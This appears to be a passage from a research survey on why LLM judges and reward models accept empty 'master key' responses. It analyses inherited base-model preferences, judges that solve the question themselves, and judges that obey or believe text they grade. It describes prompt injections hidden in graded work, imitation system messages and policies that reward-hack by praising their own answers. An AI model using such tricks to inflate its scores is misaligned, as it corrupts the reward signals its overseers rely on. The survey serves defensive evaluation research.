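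Probabilities and reward scores are different quantities, but the mathematics of reinforcement learning connects them. Suppose a trainer wants a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without drifting far from a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and sets the strength of the penalty for drifting with a constant $\beta$. The best possible policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

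where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x), \qquad c(x) = \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect their ranking. The formula does not require the two models to have a common history. Putting Gemma in the denominator and Llama in the numerator gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, which Christian and colleagues call an implicit reward.

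Used directly, the log ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. A junk token with probability $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other has a log ratio of 6.9. A real answer that goes from 5% to 20% has a log ratio of only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiply by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ in the first model and $q$ in the second:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

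The real answer now scores 0.17 and the junk token about 0.000000003. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

They then applied the measure to the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B and ranked all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above the Markdown symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

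### What identical training data leave in place

The public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept the preference pairs and all training settings the same. The main runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. They saved the model every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive token search on it.

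The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, and the remaining training, on the same pairs, did not close the rest of the gap.

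Training on more pairs helped. The researchers trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, and needed roughly 100,000 to close the gap between Llama and Gemma. The choice of collection made little difference. The 100,000 figure is a rough guide because it comes from a few runs on two small models. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. This may preserve more of the base model than full training would.

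In two other cases, the gap survived even that much data. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one. Its gap did not narrow at all during training on Skywork, and it still differed from the Llama model after 106,000 pairs. The other case was a pair of public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, which still showed a large gap after another group had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. That group had kept the base model's word-predicting layer and added a penalty to preserve its ability to write text, so the training method may have protected the inherited preferences.

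### Reward models that differ only in a random seed

Llama and Gemma differ in their data, design and developers, whereas an older experiment compared models of the same size that differed only in their random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes. The seed determined the starting weights and the sample drawn from a common body of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

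The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point on the two tasks that used human preferences. They disagreed much more when picking the best of 16 responses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two of them picked the same response. Two random picks would match about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
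|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Even chance differences in pretraining thus persist in reward models trained on identical preference data. The fine-tuning seed matters too, since two reward models built on the same pretrained model still disagreed on 30 to 45% of the choices. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) likewise found that ten reward models trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to identical responses.

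Reward models from different pretraining seeds shared some errors. Dialogue policies wrote about half their answers as lists after training against three of the five reward models individually, and also after training against the average of all five. Lists made up only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data, so counting them would not have predicted this preference. Differences between pretraining seeds cannot explain it either, but something common to all five pretraining runs might. Similarly, the same master keys work on models from several companies, so an inherited preference can explain why they work only if it comes from something those companies' pretraining had in common.

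### Evidence from other groups

Several groups have since found that the choice of base model matters, though none of them repeated the training runs on agency and communion words. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied chat models during reinforcement learning and found that their values shifted most at the start of training. The base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback data or the training method. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Replacing a Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved accuracy by 3 to 14%. However, a less accurate reward model does not necessarily have odd preferences.

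Malik and colleagues, cited by Fein and colleagues, found that reward models on average rank text written by models from their own base model's family slightly higher than other text. Reasoning openers are typical of chat models' writing, so this preference could favour them. But they found only a slight advantage between complete responses, which is a much weaker effect than giving an opener alone full marks.

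Evidence on how much the pretraining seed matters is mixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews experiments on BERT, an older language model, in which changing the pretraining seed altered task predictions less than changing the fine-tuning seed did, but did shift measures of social bias. The question is open for present-day reward models, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still lists comparing shared and separate pretraining as an experiment to be run.

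Other work shows that many biases arise after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the share of test prompts with a biased answer rose from 17.8% to 35.8% when a pretrained Olmo model was fine-tuned on example conversations. When asked for a random number, the fine-tuned model usually chose 42, which also appears as the answer in one of its training conversations. The pretrained model most often chose a different number. The biases that the paper rates as deeper more often matched the pretrained model's most common answer, so both pretraining and fine-tuning contributed.

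*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a sharper contrast. When the prompt contained a misleading cue, models abandoned an answer they knew in 5.3% of cases after pretraining and 57.7% after fine-tuning on example conversations. The pretrained Qwen model followed such cues more often than the other pretrained models. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, so pretraining may already have taught it some of a chat model's habits.

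### From favoured words to master keys

The experiments on agency and communion words show that base models influence the scores of finished reward models, but not that any string scores well regardless of the question. "Freedom" and "love" are sensible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and the preference for them reversed when the question was about the worst thing. They differ from a master key for mathematics, which is not a sensible answer to any question in the benchmark.

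Preferences on some of the other word lists depended less on the question, which makes them more like master keys. Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. But these are average differences in rank between two groups of models, and they do not show that such words outscore good answers.

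The strongest candidates come from the exhaustive searches. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that "depends" and "subjective" scored well as answers to both what the best thing ever is and what the worst is. These answers are evasive but fit many questions of opinion, so their high scores are partly deserved. The preference for them also does not seem to come from pretraining. When the researchers ranked tokens by their combined probability under both questions, "Depends" appeared near the top for the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model but for none of the pretrained ones.

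A few high-scoring tokens were meaningless as answers, so scalar reward models can rate meaningless strings above real answers even when their training data isn't poisoned. One reward model built on Llama 3 8B scored the end-of-text marker, which is practically a blank response, above every token except "LOVE". In the 2026 training runs, the Qwen reward model ended up giving its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences.

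However, both results come from a single question, and neither has been traced to a base model. The licence fragment was not among the Qwen model's top five tokens at the first saved checkpoint, so its score rose relative to theirs during later training on preference pairs. Meaningless tokens did not generally score highly either. Fragments of code were among the lowest-scoring answers in several models. Very frequent words such as "the" would have led the rankings if frequency were a dominant influence, but they did not.

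A generative judge made by prompting a chat model receives no reward training, so everything it does as a judge comes from its base model. Saying that it inherited a preference for master keys therefore explains very little. A useful explanation would have to identify which stage of training produced the preference, and account for why Qwen2.5-72B accepts master keys far more often than Qwen2.5-7B, although the two had broadly similar training.

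### Tracing a key through training

A direct test would track one key from the base model to the finished reward model. Researchers could train several base models into scalar reward models on the same preference pairs, after removing any response that consists only of a key. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, so researchers could compare bases that differ only in their seed. The test set would need several hundred unrelated questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer, the key, and a few meaningless strings of the same length as the key.

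The researchers would record the probability that each base model assigns to the key as a complete response, then compare the key's score with those of other responses throughout training. They would have to save checkpoints early and often. In the runs by Christian and colleagues, the first checkpoint came after 16,000 training examples, when much of the change may already have happened. Scores from before training would be useless because the added layer starts with random weights. If keys are inherited, the strings that a base model favours should score highest from the first few hundred examples, and different base models should have different keys even when trained on the same data. If the same key emerges gradually from every base model, the preference data are the more likely source.

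Generative judges are easier to trace because they have no added layer. At each stage from the pretrained model to the finished judge, one can give the model the full grading prompt with the key as the response and compute $\log P(\text{YES}) - \log P(\text{NO})$. Comparing this value with those for wrong answers and other meaningless strings would distinguish a preference for the key from a general tendency to answer YES.

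Both tests would show only a correlation between the base model and the finished judge. To test for a cause, researchers could adapt the check with "obedience" and "hierarchy". They would fine-tune a copy of a base model to produce an invented phrase often, then train one reward model from the copy and another from the original, using the same clean preference pairs. They would then compare how the two reward models score the phrase. If it became a master key only in the reward model built from the copy, that would show that a habit of the base model is enough to create one.

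## Judges that solve the question instead of checking the response

Qwen2.5-72B accepts far more master keys than Qwen2.5-7B, and it is also much better at answering the questions itself. According to the third explanation, that ability causes the errors. The judge works out its own answer, finds that it matches the reference answer, and writes YES without using the response.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

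*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the study that named master keys, suggests in an appendix that the largest Qwen2.5 models accept so many of these keys because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution. The researchers noticed that Claude 4 sometimes did this, against its instructions, but they rarely saw other models do it openly.

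In their account, the way a model judges depends on its size. The 0.5-billion-parameter model matches text literally, so it outputs NO whenever the response and the reference visibly differ. The 1.5- and 3-billion models detect loose similarities, such as shared units or symbols, but cannot check details and output YES too often. The 7- and 14-billion models can compare precisely and remain cautious. The 32- and 72-billion models solve the question themselves.

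Zhao and colleagues offer self-solving as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to later work, but a survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), presents it as the root cause of master keys. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high rates at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to loose matching, so even on their account self-solving cannot be the only cause. Loose matching is also a doubtful explanation for why judges accept a blank response, which has no units, symbols or meaning to match.

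A judge that solves the question will still reject a response that is just a colon if it compares its solution with that response. It will accept a master key only if it compares its solution with the reference answer instead. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question first and then use their answer as the reference. They became much better at spotting incorrect responses to questions they could answer, but worse at judging responses to questions they had got wrong.

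If a judge solves the question instead of checking the response, it should accept meaningless answers on no more questions than it can solve. Every meaningless answer should also work equally well, since the response makes no difference. The judge should stop accepting these answers when it cannot see the question or when the reference answer is wrong.

### Removing the question

Zhao and colleagues tested one of these predictions by deleting the question from the prompt, so the judge received only the response and the reference answer. The table gives false positive rates, in per cent, averaged over the ten keys.

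| Benchmark | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

The mathematical results match the hypothesis. Qwen2.5-72B went from accepting nearly nine in ten keys on GSM8K to accepting none. Zhao and colleagues call this a partial validation and describe the effect as especially pronounced in large models. The 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate did fall by more percentage points, but it started much higher. As a proportion of the original rate, the 7-billion-parameter model's drop was larger on both general benchmarks.

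NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, is the exception. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B had nothing to solve, but it still accepted the word "Solution" on 62.4% of items and a blank response on 51.3%. A long reference answer might reveal enough of the question for the judge to confirm that the reference is sensible. This is a guess, but without some such assumption, the idea that judges solve the question can't explain most of the acceptance on this benchmark.

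The drop in mathematics could also occur because the question makes an opener such as "Thought process:" look like the start of a solution. Without the question, the prompt contains two short strings, say "Thought process:" and "42", and the mismatch is hard to miss.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) provide better evidence that a question can prompt a judge to form its own answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, they gave a judge answers to factual questions without any reference or source text. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when the prompt included the question, but only 20% when it included the answer alone. They had expected the question to help, and they suggest that it led the judge to form a belief about the answer and use that belief as an internal reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment does not isolate the cause, and the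 errors were rejections of correct answers rather than acceptance of empty ones.

### Judging step by step

In the main test, the general-purpose judges had to output only YES or NO, so none except o1, which reasons before it replies, could work out a solution first. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran four judges with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, sampled five judgments per item and took the majority verdict. If judges solve the questions, letting them reason should make their acceptance rates more closely reflect their ability to solve them. The table shows the average rates on the three mathematical benchmarks, from easiest to hardest.

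| Judge | Verdict | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Immediate | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step by step | 87.6 | 51.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Immediate | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Step by step | 95.5 | 81.0 | 38.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Immediate | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Step by step | 77.9 | 42.5 | 7.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Immediate | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
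| LLaMA3-70B | Step by step | 96.7 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

The study's best evidence for self-solving is that, with step-by-step reasoning, all four judges accepted keys most often on school arithmetic and least often on competition problems. Acceptance dropped faster for the smaller model in each family. The share of problems each model can solve would follow much the same pattern. LLaMA3-8B changed the most. Its immediate verdicts were almost equally lenient on all three benchmarks, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, it accepted keys on only 7.9% of the AIME problems.

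The choice of key also mattered less when the judges reasoned step by step, as the hypothesis predicts. When LLaMA3-70B judged GSM8K responses immediately, its acceptance rates ranged from 63.4% to 89.2% depending on the key. When it reasoned step by step, they ranged only from 96.1% to 97.0%. LLaMA3-8B's range shrank from 33 points to less than four. But Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the questions each judge can solve, so we can't yet check whether a judge accepts keys on the same questions it answers correctly.

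The results outside mathematics fit this explanation less well. On the multi-subject benchmark, step-by-step judging lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.0% to 34.6%. Perhaps writing out the comparison made the larger model notice that the response was empty, but that would not explain why its rate rose on GSM8K. The 7-billion model's rate also jumped on GSM8K, which suggests that the largest models are not the only ones that solve the question themselves. The smaller model seems to do so readily when the prompt allows it.

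### Verdicts that solving cannot explain

The immediate verdicts are harder to explain with this hypothesis. LLaMA3-8B accepted a blank response on 92.0% of the AIME problems. A model of that size and generation can solve only a small share of such problems, even with unlimited space to write, so it cannot have reached the reference answer that often by solving the problems itself.

A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids this objection. The judge may approve the reference answer because it looks right for the question, without solving the question itself. The verdict would still be about the reference rather than the response, and a judge that cannot solve an AIME problem has little basis for rejecting the answer. However, this version does not predict that acceptance depends on the judge's ability, so the step-by-step results no longer support it.

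Both versions have trouble explaining the differences between keys. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of questions and a comma on 0.3%. The questions and reference answers were identical, so GPT-4o could solve as many questions, or approve as many reference answers, with either key. Something about the key must therefore determine whether the judge ignores the response. An opener that mentions solving might prompt the judge to solve the question, but then the response does affect the verdict, by acting as a kind of instruction.

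General-Verifier shows a similar split, accepting a blank response on 50.5% of the AIME problems and a full stop on none. Its standard prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question itself, so either the model solves it anyway only when the response is blank, or the acceptances have another cause.

Claude 4's behaviour suggested this hypothesis but fits it poorly. A judge that says YES when it has solved the question should accept keys more often on easy questions, but Claude 4 accepted them far more often on AIME than on the easier GSM8K. It might check simple answers as instructed and start solving only when a problem looks difficult, though no published experiment tests this.

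### Judges that overrule the reference answer

Another way to find out whether judges rely on their own answers is to give them a wrong reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using thirteen judges and four sets of factual questions. Each question had two reference answers, the original and a false one, and two full-sentence responses, one giving each answer. Each judge graded both responses against both references. Its task was always to follow the given reference, even when it was false.

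Some of the false references came from other questions whose answers were of the same type. For example, the reference answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A response naming Bing Russell should then count as correct, but judges often rejected it. On SciQ, a science question set, these replacements lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%, which is worse than guessing between two grades.

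Plausible false references reduced accuracy less, with GPT-4o falling only to 77.1% on SciQ. Judges also contradicted the reference more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, probably because they are less likely to have learned the quickly changing facts firmly.

Lee and colleagues then took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. So the judges could grade against a false reference, and they lost accuracy mainly when it contradicted their own answers.

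For each response, the table gives the percentage of SciQ verdicts that agreed with the false reference when that reference came from another question. These percentages show how the judges used their knowledge.

| Judge | Response gives the true answer | Response gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 |
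| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

In the first column, the correct verdict is a rejection, because the true answer contradicts the false reference. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rejected the true answer, while Qwen2.5-72B rejected it less than a quarter of the time. Leniency increases from 7 to 32 to 72 billion parameters, as does master key acceptance. This gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' account of size, although Qwen2.5-7B used its own knowledge too. It rejected the false answer more than 80% of the time, even though that answer matched the reference.

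Step-by-step reasoning made the conflict worse for GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 48.7 points lower with false references taken from other SciQ questions than with the original references, and reasoning widened that gap to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge had relied on its own knowledge in all of them. Models trained to reason at length did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 85.2% on the replaced SciQ references, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version, and GPT-5 scored 95.3%.

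These experiments show that many judges use their own answer and sometimes favor it over the reference, but not that judges ignore the response. With the original SciQ references, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 99.4% of the true answers and rejected 85.5% of the false ones, so its verdict depended heavily on the response. Its errors look like those of a judge that compares the response with its own answer, and such a judge would reject a lone colon. Lee and colleagues always gave the judges a response that contained an answer, so it remains untested how judges use their own solution when there is no answer to compare it with.

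### Keys that work without a question

Lyu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that master keys can fool a judge that isn't solving the question itself. They tested seven open judges on 471 mathematics problems before using the judges to train policies. They gave four of the judges Huang and colleagues' prompt, which leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense.

Under that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems and "{" on 69%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 2026 model, accepted "{" on 84.7% but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Neither model had seen the questions, and a short mathematical answer reveals almost nothing about its question, so neither could have solved them.

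The 86% is far higher than the rates Zhao and colleagues found in their no-question test, where the same Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and none of the AIME problems. The two studies used different problems and instructions. Zhao and colleagues required a bare YES or NO, whereas Lyu and colleagues let the model write up to 1,024 tokens before its verdict. Removing the question therefore does not reliably stop a judge from accepting meaningless answers, even in mathematics.

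Size also has the opposite effect here. With the same prompt and problems, Huang and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.4% for bare symbols with Qwen2.5-72B. If the comparison is fair, the larger model rarely accepts bare symbols when it has no question to solve, while the smaller one often does. That would be consistent with self-solving causing the larger model's errors and something else causing the smaller model's. But the 0.4% covers a range of symbols and the 69% covers only one, and Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's rate can differ from its family's average by as much as 67 points.

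The judge may fill in what the response is missing instead of replacing the response with its own solution. The small verifier that treated "{" as a set containing 0.3 took the missing number from the reference answer, without solving anything. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a logic solution derived its conclusion without citing a rule it needed. Language-model judges accepted the solution, apparently supplying the rule themselves, while a formal checker rejected the step. A judge needs only something to copy from to complete a response this way, so it can happen with or without a question.

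Not all newer models share the weakness. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, was given the same prompt as Qwen3.6 and accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. It is presumably at least as good at mathematics as the 2024 models, so skill at solving problems does not by itself make a judge accept keys. But the prompt did not include the question, so the result cannot show whether Qwen3.8 would substitute its own solution if it had one.

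### Pairing a master key with a wrong reference

Zhao and colleagues always paired their keys with correct reference answers, and Lee and colleagues used false references but no keys. Pairing keys with false references would test the hypothesis. A judge that compares its own solution with the reference should accept a colon when the reference is right and reject it when the reference is wrong. A judge that leans towards YES when the response gives it no evidence should accept the colon in both cases.

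The test could also measure how much of a judge's error comes from self-solving. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the judge uses its own solution in place of the response, $p$ the probability that this solution is correct, and $b$ the rate at which the judge accepts the key on all other questions. If its solution practically never coincides with the wrong reference, the acceptance rates are

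$$A_{\text{right}} = sp + (1-s)\,b, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = (1-s)\,b,$$

and subtracting gives $A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}} = sp$. Suppose that a judge accepts a key on 88% of questions with the right reference and 12% with a wrong one, and solves 95% of the questions when asked to. Then $s = 0.76/0.95 = 0.8$, so the judge substitutes its own solution four times out of five. If the two acceptance rates were equal, $s$ would be zero.

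The calculation assumes that $b$ does not depend on the reference, so the wrong references should be plausible. A judge might reject anything paired with Bing Russell only because the prompt looks broken. Plausible wrong answers would also help distinguish solving from the weaker version of the hypothesis, since a judge that only checks whether the reference looks reasonable would often approve them.

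The test is most informative on questions that the judge answers incorrectly. A judge that solves the question itself should reject the key when given the true reference answer, because its own answer differs from the reference. It should accept the same key if the experimenter replaces the reference with the judge's own wrong answer. Neither a preference for particular strings nor a general leaning towards YES would predict this reversal. Researchers would need to run the test with both immediate and step-by-step verdicts, because LLaMA3-8B's results suggest that the same judge can accept keys for different reasons in the two formats.

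## Judges that obey or believe the text they grade

GPT-4o accepts some openers far more often than a comma on the same questions and reference answers, so the words in a response must affect its verdict. The fourth explanation is that a judge treats a response much as a chat model treats a user's message. It may follow an instruction in the response, take a claim in it as true, or continue from where it stops.

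### One stream of text

A generative judge receives its grading instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response as one sequence of tokens. Chat models use role tags to mark whether text comes from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool. But grading prompts often put the response in the same message as the instructions. In the prompt that Huang and colleagues used, only the label "Extracted Answer" distinguishes the response from the rest of the message.

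Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a chat model, adds to the problem. Its examples pair requests with responses that carry them out, so the model learns to act on text that reads like a request. Ordinary examples do not teach it not to act on the same words when they appear inside a quoted document.

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make this mistake. They gave each model a task, such as translation, and a text in which they had hidden three harmless fragments that resembled instructions, such as a leftover note about formatting. A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three. Among Qwen3 models answering without reasoning first, the pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Further reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5%, so models can learn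 to keep instructions and data apart.

Role tags separate kinds of text less reliably than they appear to. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role it assigns to each token. They put the same web text inside every kind of tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they tested a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with its normal tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The style of the text evidently mattered more than its label. This role confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent with planted text, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was weakest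 to 70% where it was strongest.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing internal states directly.

The 2026 paper measured the distance between instruction text and user text inside Llama 3.1 8B. The distance grew from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at the eighth layer, then shrank towards the output. The two sets of text came from different collections, so part of the distance may reflect content and style instead of role. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that delimiters and role labels help but do not create a hard boundary.

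### Obeying, believing and continuing

A response can influence a judge in three ways, which need separate evidence:

- **Obeying.** The response contains a command to the grader, and the judge carries it out, even if nothing else in the response supports the verdict.
- **Believing.** The response asserts that its answer is correct, and the judge treats the assertion as evidence.
- **Continuing.** The response begins a solution, and the judge treats it as if the rest had followed.

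The third case rests on the fact that language models learn to predict the next token, and a solution usually follows "Let's solve this problem step by step." A judge that writes out its reasoning could supply that solution itself. A judge limited to YES or NO can't write one, but its internal state after reading the opener might still resemble its state after reading a complete solution.

Reversing the message in the response would help separate the cases. A judge that obeys instructions should fail a correct answer when the response tells it to, and a judge that believes claims should become stricter when the response states that its answer is wrong. An opener that announces a solution has no opposite, but researchers could compare it with a sentence of the same length and style that does not announce one.

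None of the ten keys in Zhao and colleagues' main test contains a command or a claim to be correct. Six are openers or headings, which only the third case could cover, and the other four are blank or punctuation.

### Thirteen kinds of empty response

Huang and colleagues tested all three kinds of influence, along with strings that carry no message. They wrote several responses of each of 13 types, then randomly chose one of each type for each of their 471 mathematics problems. The table gives acceptance rates in per cent for some of the general-purpose judges, and its last row averages all twelve. An imitation system message is a command written to look as if it came from the system's operator. The R1-distilled model is a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

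| Judge | Command | Imitation system message | Claim of authority | Unsupported explanation | Single word of approval | Bare symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.6 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.5 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 61.6 | 5.9 | 29.7 |
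| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 13.6 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 37.8 | 0.2 | 18.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 4.3 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 42.9 | 1.3 | 22.7 |
| Average of twelve | 8.2 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 24.0 | 2.7 | 13.8 |

Unsupported explanations worked best. These responses assert that the answer is correct and mention a check or a theorem, but contain no working and no answer. A single word of approval makes the same claim but almost always failed, so the appearance of an argument seems to have helped. This fits the third case about as well as the second.

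Qwen2.5-72B resisted nearly everything except imitation system messages, which accounted for about two thirds of its errors in this test. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models assign authority to text according to how it sounds.

This explanation has trouble with bare symbols, which give a judge nothing to obey or believe, yet on average were accepted more often than commands or claims of authority. The comparison with commands is imperfect because several commands specify a different verdict format from the one in the grading prompt, so a judge that obeyed them exactly may not have been counted as fooled. Claims of authority do not have this problem, and judges still accepted them less often than symbols.

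The mathematics-specialised models were also much easier to fool than the general chat models. Across all 13 types, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of the responses, compared with 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. If a tendency to follow instructions were the main cause, we would expect the general chat models to do at least as badly.

### Commands hidden in student work

Studies of automatic grading provide clearer evidence of obedience. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to each of 100 Estonian school essays, telling the grader to give full marks. GPT-4.1 then scored the essays on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points. Scores rose by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained at least two points.

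Even so, GPT-4.1 did not fully follow the command. Its average for the full set of essays from that school year was about 17.8 points, which left roughly nine to gain, and the command added about 70% of those. Karjus and colleagues describe the test as small and unsystematic, and their prompt included no protection against such commands.

In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 30 questions, 100 student answers to each, and five grader models. To the answers they added handwritten commands, commands refined by another model, or long lists of invented grading examples in which every answer earned full marks. On average, the additions raised the score in 56.9% of cases.

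Handwritten commands raised the score every time with Llama-3.1-8B, but less than 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some graders wrote in their rationales that they were following the updated instruction, which is direct evidence that they obeyed it. Claude was much more vulnerable to the invented examples, which work by setting a pattern. A judge that resists commands may therefore still continue a pattern, so training against one weakness may not remove the other.

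Warnings in the grading prompt helped, but handwritten commands still raised the score more than half the time with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the training pipeline for *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) also warn their judge, telling it to treat everything in a proof as content to evaluate and to ignore any attempt to change the grading standard. They accept a proof only if eight separate reviews find no error.

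Both grading studies inserted text alongside a real answer, so they show that commands can raise a grade, but not how often a command alone would pass as an answer.

### Policies that vouch for their own answers

Policies sometimes learn on their own to exploit a judge's tendency to believe the text it grades. Several cases come from training with rubrics, in which a judge scores a response against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites He et al., who saw models fool the judge by writing long evaluations of their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained policies whose responses claim to be correct or to meet the rubric, and a judge can score such responses highly. Its researchers regraded the responses with instructions not to reward these claims alone.

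A judge's bias toward self-praise can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bonus for self-praise to the reward. On one dataset, the policy began to exploit it only around step 478, compared with step 116 for a bonus on particular words. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, so learning the task did not make self-praise more common.

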